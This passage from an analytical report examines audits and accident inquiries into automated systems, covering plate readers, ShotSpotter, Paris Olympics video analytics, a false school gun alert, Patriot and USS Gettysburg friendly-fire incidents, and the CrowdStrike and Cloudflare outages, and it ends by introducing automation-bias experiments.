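These discoveries depended on someone keeping and reading logs. Austin's police checked their programme every quarter during a trial year. In *APD License Plate Reader*, the Austin Office of the City Auditor found their figures generally accurate, though some data were missing or late. In California, the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that reviews local government, found that audit materials varied in scope and rigour. The panel found no current data sharing outside the state, but most police forces had not documented how they controlled sharing within it.

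Logs can also expose officers who track people for private reasons. According to the Institute for Justice, reporters noticed unusual patterns in a Florida sheriff's audit data, which led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Kantra (2026) reports that a Georgia sheriff credited Flock's Audit Assistance tool with uncovering misuse by three former deputies. The tool flags patterns for a supervisor to review, such as one officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Flock is requiring all police customers to adopt a set of accountability tools by the end of 2026.

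Outsiders may now find such patterns harder to spot. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, a post on an activist site, quotes a police officer's statement that Flock removed officers' names and number plates from its network audit logs in December 2025. The stated purpose was to protect officers and active investigations. Without those two fields, 300 searches for one woman's car are hard to tell from ordinary searches.

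DeFlock, cited by Watford, counted more than 50 agencies or communities that cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off cameras in the first part of 2026. The Texas Tribune found that a state agency had spent at least $30 million from a car insurance fee on Flock cameras, and later reported that Governor Greg Abbott had halted state funding. That money had helped to install at least 3,200 cameras, about a quarter of the estimated total. The Texas order only stops state money, so a city can keep its cameras running if it finds other funding. Dallas police decided to cancel 321 cameras from 15 September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding*. Florida's governor went further and banned Flock cameras from state highways.

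### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, made by the US company SoundThinking, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood to detect and locate gunfire. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if a bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, its source is about 170 metres closer to the first. Software combines several such differences to locate the source, and filters out sounds that are unlikely to be shots. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, staff at a review centre then decide whether to send police an alert. SoundThinking's *San Francisco’s Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology* claims that officers receive a verified alert within about 60 seconds of the shot. The human check must therefore take less than a minute, and it happens before anyone has looked for cartridge cases or witnesses.

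Two older audits found that officers responding to ShotSpotter alerts seldom confirmed a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of a Gun-Related Crime* (2021) reported that the alerts also changed how police behaved. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed Shooting Occurred* (2024) found that 13 per cent of alerts were confirmed as shootings. In the eight months it sampled, officers went to 7,262 incidents that they could not confirm as shootings.

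SoundThinking claims 97 per cent accuracy, citing *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics prepared for the company. That figure can be consistent with a much lower rate of confirmed shootings. If police received 1,000 alerts, they might confirm 130 shootings, establish that 30 alerts were wrong and find nothing conclusive about the other 840. Counting only confirmed shootings as correct would give an accuracy of 13 per cent. Counting every alert as correct unless police reported an error would give 97 per cent. The 840 inconclusive alerts may include both shots fired into the air that left no trace and other noises, such as cars backfiring.

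The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight of Its Agreement with ShotSpotter* found that the company had met the performance targets in its contract, which focused on avoiding missed shootings. A company judged mainly on misses has good reason to report doubtful sounds to the police.

A newer evaluation is more favourable. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) compares alerts with emergency calls about gunfire from 2018 to 2023 and classes 63 per cent of alerts and 61 per cent of calls as productive. However, the auditors counted "no report needed" as productive, and 45 per cent of both alerts and calls ended that way. Only 16 per cent of alerts and 14 per cent of calls led to a written report, and fewer than 1 per cent of either led to an arrest. About a quarter of both were unfounded.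 The sensors therefore meet the modest standard of being roughly as reliable as residents who call the police.

The time from a report to officers setting out was about 63 per cent shorter for gunshot sensor alerts, although the auditors did not measure when officers arrived. The number of people with confirmed gunshot injuries stayed at about 200 a year before and after the city expanded the system, but that count can't show whether faster help saved any of them.

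Emergency calls about gunfire in Pittsburgh fell from just over 2,000 in 2012 to 780 in 2024. Residents may have stopped calling because they assume the sensors have already reported the shots. That assumption would be dangerous in the two-thirds of the city the sensors don't cover.

### Video analysis at the Paris Olympics

SNCF, the French state railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. A 2023 French law let software analyse live video at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software alerts staff to eight kinds of situation, such as an abandoned object or a dangerously dense crowd. People decide whether each alert is real and whether to act, according to NDTV. Unlike live facial recognition, the software doesn't identify anyone.

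The law also created an independent committee, the Comité d'évaluation, to evaluate the trial. Its members visited Olympic sites and questioned the four users: SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes. The committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées au moyen de systèmes de vidéoprotection* (2025), relies largely on the users' own counts. Each user defined a correct alert differently, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

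| Situation | User and period | Alerts | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
| Entry into a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 26% |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |
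| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 67% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% |

The software did best when it only had to detect a person or vehicle in the wrong place. To recognise an abandoned bag, it also had to determine whether the owner was nearby, and it failed when the owner was sitting down or out of the picture. It mistook benches, puddles and seated homeless people for luggage. After early tests, the Paris police stopped using it to detect people who had fallen, because it confused them with any object of a similar size.

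A technically correct alert can still be useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Another 81 correctly detected cleaning equipment that staff had put down. SNCF considered the remaining 21, or 8 per cent of the total, relevant.

During the Cannes film festival, the software raised more alerts than staff could check. Of 37,194 alerts, staff processed 25,639 and left the other 11,555 unprocessed. None of the alerts they processed required anyone to go and look. Results improved at later events, after the city chose better camera positions and raised the threshold for an alert.

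But a higher threshold can also hide failures. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd surges so high that it received no surge alerts, true or false, during the Olympics. Nobody knows how many real events the software missed, because finding out would have required people to watch the same video in full, which the users rarely did. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing site east of Paris, the software spotted two police patrols that had entered a forbidden area. The police did not check whether it had missed other patrols until the committee asked, and they found none.

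The alerts led to very few interventions. RATP's staff passed only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to their command post during the Olympics. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software, at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF recorded three during the Olympics and one during the Paralympics. The committee attributes the low numbers partly to the exceptional number of officers on duty, who would have seen most incidents anyway. It found the software more useful at places such as Vaires-sur-Marne, where patrols could not watch all of a large uninhabited island. The software might therefore give better results in an ordinary year with fewer police, but the trial doesn't prove this.

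The software's results improved over time because people adjusted the settings and learned to work with it, not because it retrained itself in use. In normal operation, the screen showed the type of event but did not mark what had triggered the alert. RATP would have liked a mark on the image, whereas SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without the software influencing them.

Politicians have nevertheless moved to prolong the trial, which was due to end in March 2025. A French Sénat committee considered the results too limited to justify either keeping the software or dropping it. The Constitutional Council rejected a first extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the transport bill it was attached to, according to the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed extending the trial to 31 December 2027. *Amendement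 N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have brought that date forward by a year, but it failed. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed replacing 2027 with 2030. Another, to a bill called RIPOST, would have banned the use of such software at political and trade union gatherings.

### A gun alert at a Baltimore County school

Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, uses software called Omnilert to search camera images for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or notify the police. Other administrators receive the same alerts, but only for information.

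On 20 October 2025 a student at Kenwood High School was sitting outside after football practice with a bag of crisps. Omnilert raised an alert at 7:04 p.m. Safety staff and a county police representative reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's assigned police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation. According to the student's account in The Baltimore Banner, police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the empty bag.

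The Baltimore Banner describes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported in November. Fifteen people had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone. The investigators noted that someone doing this could miss the later message cancelling the alert. The school system said it had trained staff in person before switching the software on, but could not produce attendance records. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages.

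The reviewers recognised the mistake quickly, but an alert had already reached people who could call the police without them. For the human check to be effective, either a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, or the first alert should go only to the reviewers. Alerting only the reviewers first is safer for a student whose snack is mistaken for a gun, but it leaves a principal uninformed for a minute or two if the gun is real.

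Fewer than 1 per cent of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. Some of the others may have been correct, since a school police officer's own gun might cause an alert, but the low rate should lead anyone who receives one to expect a cancellation. The inspector general also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it considers objects and not a person's race. That is weak evidence, as software can make more errors with one group without using race as an input. The Black student's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called for help about a white student, which an examination of the software can't answer.

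### Border towers

Towers along the US border carry cameras and sometimes radar, with a range of roughly 13 kilometres. Newer ones scan an area, analyse what they detect and alert Border Patrol agents, according to Fortune (2026). A person walking from the edge of that range at 1.3 metres per second needs nearly three hours to reach the tower, so agents usually have time to check an alert before acting on it. Supporters say the towers free agents from watching screens. Experts have warned that the software may be biased.

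Section 90004 of the U.S. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, the budget law of July 2025, provides about $6.2 billion for border technology. It forbids spending the money on towers that the border agency has not "tested and accepted" as autonomous. The law defines an autonomous system as one that uses artificial intelligence or similar software to find, classify and follow people or objects "accurately" and in real time, and that can make operational adjustments without continuous human control. A camera that turns by itself to follow someone would presumably qualify, even if an agent decides everything that happens next. This is a much smaller delegation than in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which concerns attacking a target.

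The law sets no figure for "accurately", and the agency that buys the towers also tests them. The public cannot learn from a tower's certification how often it mistakes cattle for people. When the law passed, only Anduril's towers met the condition, according to The Intercept's *Trump’s Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025). General Dynamics has since obtained certification too, as Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification* reports.

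In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Border Patrol needed better data before it could assess how much its surveillance technology helped agents. The audit predates the autonomous towers now on sale, so it did not test their accuracy.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

Police in Xinjiang used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and home visits, and to tell officials whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the app that connected officials to the platform, with technical help from Cure53, a German security company. It published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

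Officials used the app to enter personal details, report behaviour they considered suspicious and receive orders to investigate people. The platform could flag someone for using an unusual amount of electricity or for leaving their registered area without permission. The app also listed people who avoided using their front door as suspicious. An official then investigated and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious, so there was a human check. But the app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and they probably risked more blame for clearing someone than for not clearing them.

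Human Rights Watch could see what the app asked officials to record, but the code on a phone did not contain all the rules the central computers used to combine the answers. The code also could not show how often the flags were right. Accuracy is hardly the issue for many flags, because an electricity meter may correctly show that a family used more power than usual when the family has done nothing wrong.

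According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published later in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps.

Newer research covers more of China but relies on less direct evidence. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared government purchases of facial recognition software with records of protests. They found that local unrest led to more purchases and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Purchase contracts can show this pattern across many cities, but not what officers did when they received an alert.

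### What access allowed the evaluators to find

Auditors could use search logs to establish who had looked up a car, but not to find plates that the camera had misread without anyone noticing. New York's comptroller could read both ShotSpotter's contract and the alert records, so he could compare what the city paid for with what its officers found. The French committee learned more about the causes of errors because its members visited the sites. At Vaires-sur-Marne, they noted that animals, insects and branches moving in the wind were setting off intrusion alerts. In Xinjiang, nobody outside the government could visit a control room, and the app revealed what police were instructed to do but not what resulted.

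Even evaluators with good access could rarely tell what a system had missed. The French committee wanted staff to stage events, such as abandoning an object or entering a forbidden area, to test whether the software detected them. The National Physical Laboratory had used this method when it sent volunteers past face recognition cameras. The method doesn't require the maker's code. A railway could leave 50 suitcases in its stations at known times and count the alerts, and a police force could add one of its own cars to the hot list and drive it past every camera in town.

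## Accident inquiries: air defence shootdowns and failed security updates

A test with planted suitcases can show how often a system fails. Accident investigators instead work backwards from one failure, often with records that auditors never see, such as radar recordings, watch logs and the memory contents of a crashed computer. Official inquiries examined how Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and how the cruiser USS Gettysburg did so in 2024. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each published an account of a faulty file its own systems had sent to computers around the world.

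### Patriot in the Iraq war

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer uses flight path and other features to classify objects on the radar, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends targets and an operator launches the interceptor. In automatic mode, the computer launches interceptors at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator vetoes the launch. Automatic mode makes most sense against ballistic missiles, which can approach at more than a kilometre per second and may arrive several at a time.

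This design was poorly suited to the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic" and reported that operators had been trained to trust the software. The panel accepted that crews would need such a design against heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

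On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the object through IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that prompts aircraft to identify themselves, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement allowed them to do so in self-defence, and they launched.

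The summary attributes the launch to the crew, so people apparently decided to fire at the Tornado. They relied on the computer's incorrect classification. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a descending jet that did not answer IFF met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because it would have been heading for the crew's own radar. The crew had been trained to engage early, with little training in recognising false alarms.

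IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board concluded that it had developed a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit did not show some power failures, so the airmen probably did not know that their IFF had failed. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from headquarters, not that its missiles fired by themselves.

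American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on a failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item. The British board also found a transponder fault, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned the battery: its criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation, and missing codes. The American explanation would lead an air force to repair its transponders, but the British list suggests that the battery could have made the same mistake with any aircraft whose transponder failed to answer.

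On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board's public summary mentions that the system mistook one of the two lost aircraft, which must have been White's, for a ballistic missile. The panel's full report is classified. *Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, says that a headquarters saw an apparent missile attack and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer launched as soon as the launchers were ready. If that is right, the officers thought they still had to decide whether to fire, but they had already made that decision by leaving the system in automatic mode.

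The Defense Science Board also considered how many chances for error there had been. With 60 batteries in the field and so many flights, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, the two shootdowns amount to one error per million. But real targets were rare, as they are in network defence, and even this rate did great harm. Of the eleven targets in the panel's summary, nine were enemy missiles and two, or nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft.

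Patriot's main job was missile defence, and the panel counted eight of its nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It still recommended a protocol that would give operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and a lasting fix for Mode 4, whose poor performance had already been obvious in many exercises. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

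These events happened more than 20 years ago. The panel expected Patriot to merge into a successor called MEADS by about 2015, but the US Army never bought that system and has upgraded Patriot instead. US forces have also replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5. Giving operators more control is harder than replacing equipment. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had control of the launch, and a second confirmation button would have given them no new information about the aircraft.

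### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were coming in to land, and the ship's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships. The group had just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions in Yemen, and the Houthis had been responding with drones and cruise missiles for hours.

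Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the sequence in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* from the Navy's redacted investigation. In his account, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23. The captain, the tactical action officer and the officer responsible for anti-air warfare were involved in the decision. At 23:24 the ship announced over the radio that it was engaging and fired its first missile. The second followed about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26. By these accounts, the officers had one to three minutes to decide.

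The pilot and weapons officer of the leading jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. The crew of the other jet accelerated and manoeuvred, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Everyone survived. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

In these accounts, officers decided on each launch, as Aegis crews normally do. The relevant automation came earlier, when the ship's systems combined radar, IFF and data from other units into the symbols on the officers' displays. The Navy's investigators examined both the equipment and the people who used it.

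The equipment was in poor condition. According to Shukla, the ship's IFF had failed an average of eleven times a day in the preceding week, and five times in the last five hours. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches because a helicopter was landing. The radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too. Part of the IFF trouble came from a software fault in Aegis that Gettysburg's crew could not have fixed that night. The Navy later found the same fault on other ships.

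The crew made errors about the state of their own equipment and their own side's plans. They did not report the latest IFF failures to the strike group, and the sailors on watch at the time of the launches did not know IFF was not working. Carrier staff could not remember anyone from the cruiser's air defence team attending the rehearsal for the strike, and the crew had only a few printed slides from the briefing. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone labelled the two jets "unknown". Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group it was supposed to protect.

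An unanswered IFF query can mean that the aircraft is hostile or that the equipment is broken. Suppose that nine out of ten unidentified tracks near the carrier are friendly, and that working IFF gets a reply from 99 per cent of friendly aircraft. Of 100 tracks, the 10 hostile ones don't reply, and neither does 0.9 of the 90 friendly ones on average. A silent track is therefore hostile with a probability of

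10 / (10 + 0.9) = 92 per cent.

If the ship's IFF misses half of all replies, 45 friendly aircraft appear silent, and the probability falls to

10 / (10 + 45) = 18 per cent.

These numbers are invented. The display might look the same in both cases, so an officer has to know the state of the equipment before a missing reply can justify firing. Some of Gettysburg's crew did know, since the watch officer's logbook listed the failures.

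The investigation placed most of the blame on the captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives organisational causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake strongly enough. It doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16 failures, so a reader who saw only the press release would take the incident for a purely human failure.

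Other officers could have intervened. The strike group worked by "command by negation", a form of supervision by veto in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had taken for a missile, and that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. At one launch every 40 seconds, a ship could fire about seven missiles in that time. To spare the second jet, an order given after the first launch would have had to come within 40 seconds.

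The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Officials told TWZ and other media that it has also spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. The published report leaves out names, penalties and many of the conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether the new software clearly warns officers when IFF has failed. Such a warning would address the mistake more directly than general training. Shukla adds that the incident led to a sharp reduction in flight operations and to more restrictive air defence procedures, so the fear of a second mistake also limited operations.

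In 2026, Kuwaiti air defence operators shot down three US F-15E jets during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived, according to Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the crew, the software or both failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals. No government appears to have published an inquiry that answers this, so the case can't yet count as evidence about automation.

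### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on each computer they want to protect. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when the computer starts so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. But a serious fault in the kernel crashes the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

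In July 2024 CrowdStrike had two ways of updating its sensor. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the sensor were tested extensively, then released to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", small files that describe new suspicious behaviour, went straight to customers' machines after an automatic check. CrowdStrike did not classify these files as code, and customers could not delay them.

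On 19 July at 04:09 UTC the company released such a file to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The file set the sensor to compare 21 properties of certain events with given patterns, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had existed since February, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why it went undetected. In the tests and in the earlier files, the pattern for the 21st property was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The program that checked new files assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list, although this is a routine precaution in programming. A correct count, a test without a wildcard or a check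 on the length of the list would have prevented the crash.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). That is an average of

8,500,000 / 78 = about 109,000 machines a minute.

People at the affected organisations saw a blue error screen, often with no explanation. Many machines went into a reboot loop, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports, because the sensor loaded the same file each time they started. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not help those that crashed before connecting to the network. Staff often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If each repair took ten minutes, a modest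 assumption made here for illustration, repairing all 8.5 million machines would take about 1.4 million working hours. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of these machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have had a clear reason to stop. It already released new sensor versions in stages. It presumably made an exception for the small files because attackers change their methods quickly and a delay leaves customers exposed. That argument is stronger for a file that blocks an attack already under way than for one that collects data on possible techniques.

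CrowdStrike has since corrected the count, added the missing length check and tested each property without wildcards. New files now go to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups, with a pause to check for crashes before each step. Customers can also choose where and when to install them. A hospital could, for example, update its office computers in the morning and the machines in its operating theatres a day later. Those machines would have weaker protection for that day, and someone at the hospital would have to decide which ones can wait.

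Before the outage, even a careful customer had little protection. An organisation could choose to stay a version or two behind on the sensor software, but that setting did not control the separate update path that delivered the faulty file. The file affected every sensor version from February 2024 onwards, so the organisation's computers would probably have crashed anyway.

### Cloudflare's bot file

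Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that no employee wrote or approved. The company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the outage the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely it is that a web request comes from a bot. The file lists the properties of a request, called features, that the model should use to make this estimate. Cloudflare's software rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

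That morning, engineers changed the access permissions in the database that the software uses to build the list. The query then also returned entries from a second set of tables, so many features appeared in the list more than once. The program that reads the list had reserved memory for 200 features, far more than the roughly 60 in use. The duplicates pushed the list past that limit, and the program stopped with an error instead of continuing with the previous list. Visitors to many websites that Cloudflare serves then saw an error page.

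Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero, the score for traffic that almost certainly comes from a bot. Those who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away real visitors. This failure could be harder to notice than the crash, because a shop might have seen only that its sales had stopped.

Engineers saw the errors within minutes but misread them. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, and the query produced a faulty file only when it ran on an updated part. For a while, good and bad files alternated, so the network recovered and failed again. Staff suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, especially after the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, coincidentally went down at the same time. A gradual database change is normally safer, but each file the query produced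 still went to the whole network at once.

Customers began to see errors at 11:28 UTC. Engineers stopped the software from producing new files at 14:24, by which time it could have produced about 35 more. By 14:30 they had replaced the faulty file with an earlier version, and most traffic flowed normally. The last services recovered at 17:06. Customers could do little during the outage because most could not log in to the control panel, where they might have changed their settings.

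Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own automatically generated files as strictly as it checks customer input, and would add more switches for turning off a single feature across the whole network. With such a switch, engineers could have let traffic through without bot scores, keeping websites reachable but exposing them to more bots. Before Cloudflare finished this work, another configuration change sent to the whole network at once caused an outage of about 25 minutes on 5 December. Later that month, Cloudflare announced that it would release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software.

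### Where each failure lay, and how long it took to stop

| Case | Where the failure lay | Who could have stopped it | How long stopping took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | Data (no IFF reply) and broad criteria, then a launch by the crew | The battery's crew | Nobody stopped it; the crew had about a minute |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Classification as a ballistic missile, then apparently an automatic launch | The crew or its headquarters, by leaving automatic mode | Unknown |
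| Gettysburg | Data (no IFF reply), then a decision by officers | The captain, or an officer above him | No order to stop for almost five minutes |
| CrowdStrike | A faulty file and an update path without stages | CrowdStrike | 78 minutes; repairs took about ten days |
| Cloudflare | A faulty file and an update path without stages | Cloudflare | About three hours; full recovery took over five and a half |

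In every row, people or software relied on something from their own side. Gettysburg's officers relied on their IFF equipment, CrowdStrike's sensor loaded a file that CrowdStrike had checked, and Cloudflare's network used a list from Cloudflare's own database. Engineers usually design checks against enemies and careless customers, so internal faults may face fewer checks. A useful precaution in both fields is to decide beforehand what the system should do when an internal input is missing or absurd. Cloudflare's program could have kept the previous list. A ship's display could mark every unanswered IFF query as unreliable while the equipment is failing.

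Human approval would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. People approved the shot at the Tornado and, by the published accounts, both of Gettysburg's launches. Their approval didn't prevent the mistakes because their information was wrong and they had little time to question it. An engineer approving each of Cloudflare's bot files would have had to read 288 a day, and would probably have stopped reading carefully within a week. A program that compared the length of each new file with the last one would have caught the fault every time.

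The Cloudflare outage was also easier to undo than the CrowdStrike one, because Cloudflare's engineers controlled the failed machines and could send them a good file. CrowdStrike withdrew its file more than twice as fast, but its correction could not reach computers that no longer started. The time a maker needs to stop an update is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Customers should also ask whether a machine can still receive a correction after a bad update.

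All of these inquiries came from organisations with an interest in the result. The US Navy investigated its own ship and then withheld much of what it found. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote about their own mistakes while their customers were deciding whether to stay. However, CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code, and both companies' technical explanations are specific enough for other engineers to judge whether they make sense. The Tornado shootdown is the only case here that a second country's armed forces also investigated, and their investigators found more fault with the battery than the Americans did.

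Inquiries also cover only the days when something went badly wrong. Air Force Times reported that Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, but the public doesn't know how many friendly aircraft passed Aegis ships safely in that period. Cloudflare's software produces about 105,000 bot files a year, and hardly anyone hears about those that work. Without totals that include the successes, nobody can calculate how often these systems fail or whether people would have done better without them. An inquiry into a mistaken shot also leaves out any crew that was right to hesitate and any crew that an automatic launch saved.

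A long run without accidents can also mislead people. CrowdStrike released four earlier files of the same type without problems between March and April 2024, and later listed these successes among its reasons for trusting the 19 July file. But all four had a wildcard in the 21st field, so using them had never tested the part that failed.

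## Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can plant mistakes in a machine's advice and count how many people notice them. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. They also look for the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

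Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer examines every alert, catches 80 of the wrong ones and lets 20 through. A hurried reviewer is just as good at spotting errors but examines only one alert in ten and approves the rest unread. He sees 10 of the wrong alerts, catches 8 and lets 92 through. A distrustful reviewer rejects every other alert without looking. She lets only 50 wrong alerts through, but she rejects 450 of the 900 correct ones.

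Officially, a person has decided on every alert in all three cases. Careful and hurried reviewers differ only in how often they examine the alerts. This is hard to study in a laboratory because participants asked to judge ten or twenty cases usually examine all of them. Most experiments therefore measure how well people judge the cases they examine, and reveal little about how many they would examine at work.

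### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare the aircraft's features, such as wing and tail shape, with a guide. After they answered, most received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

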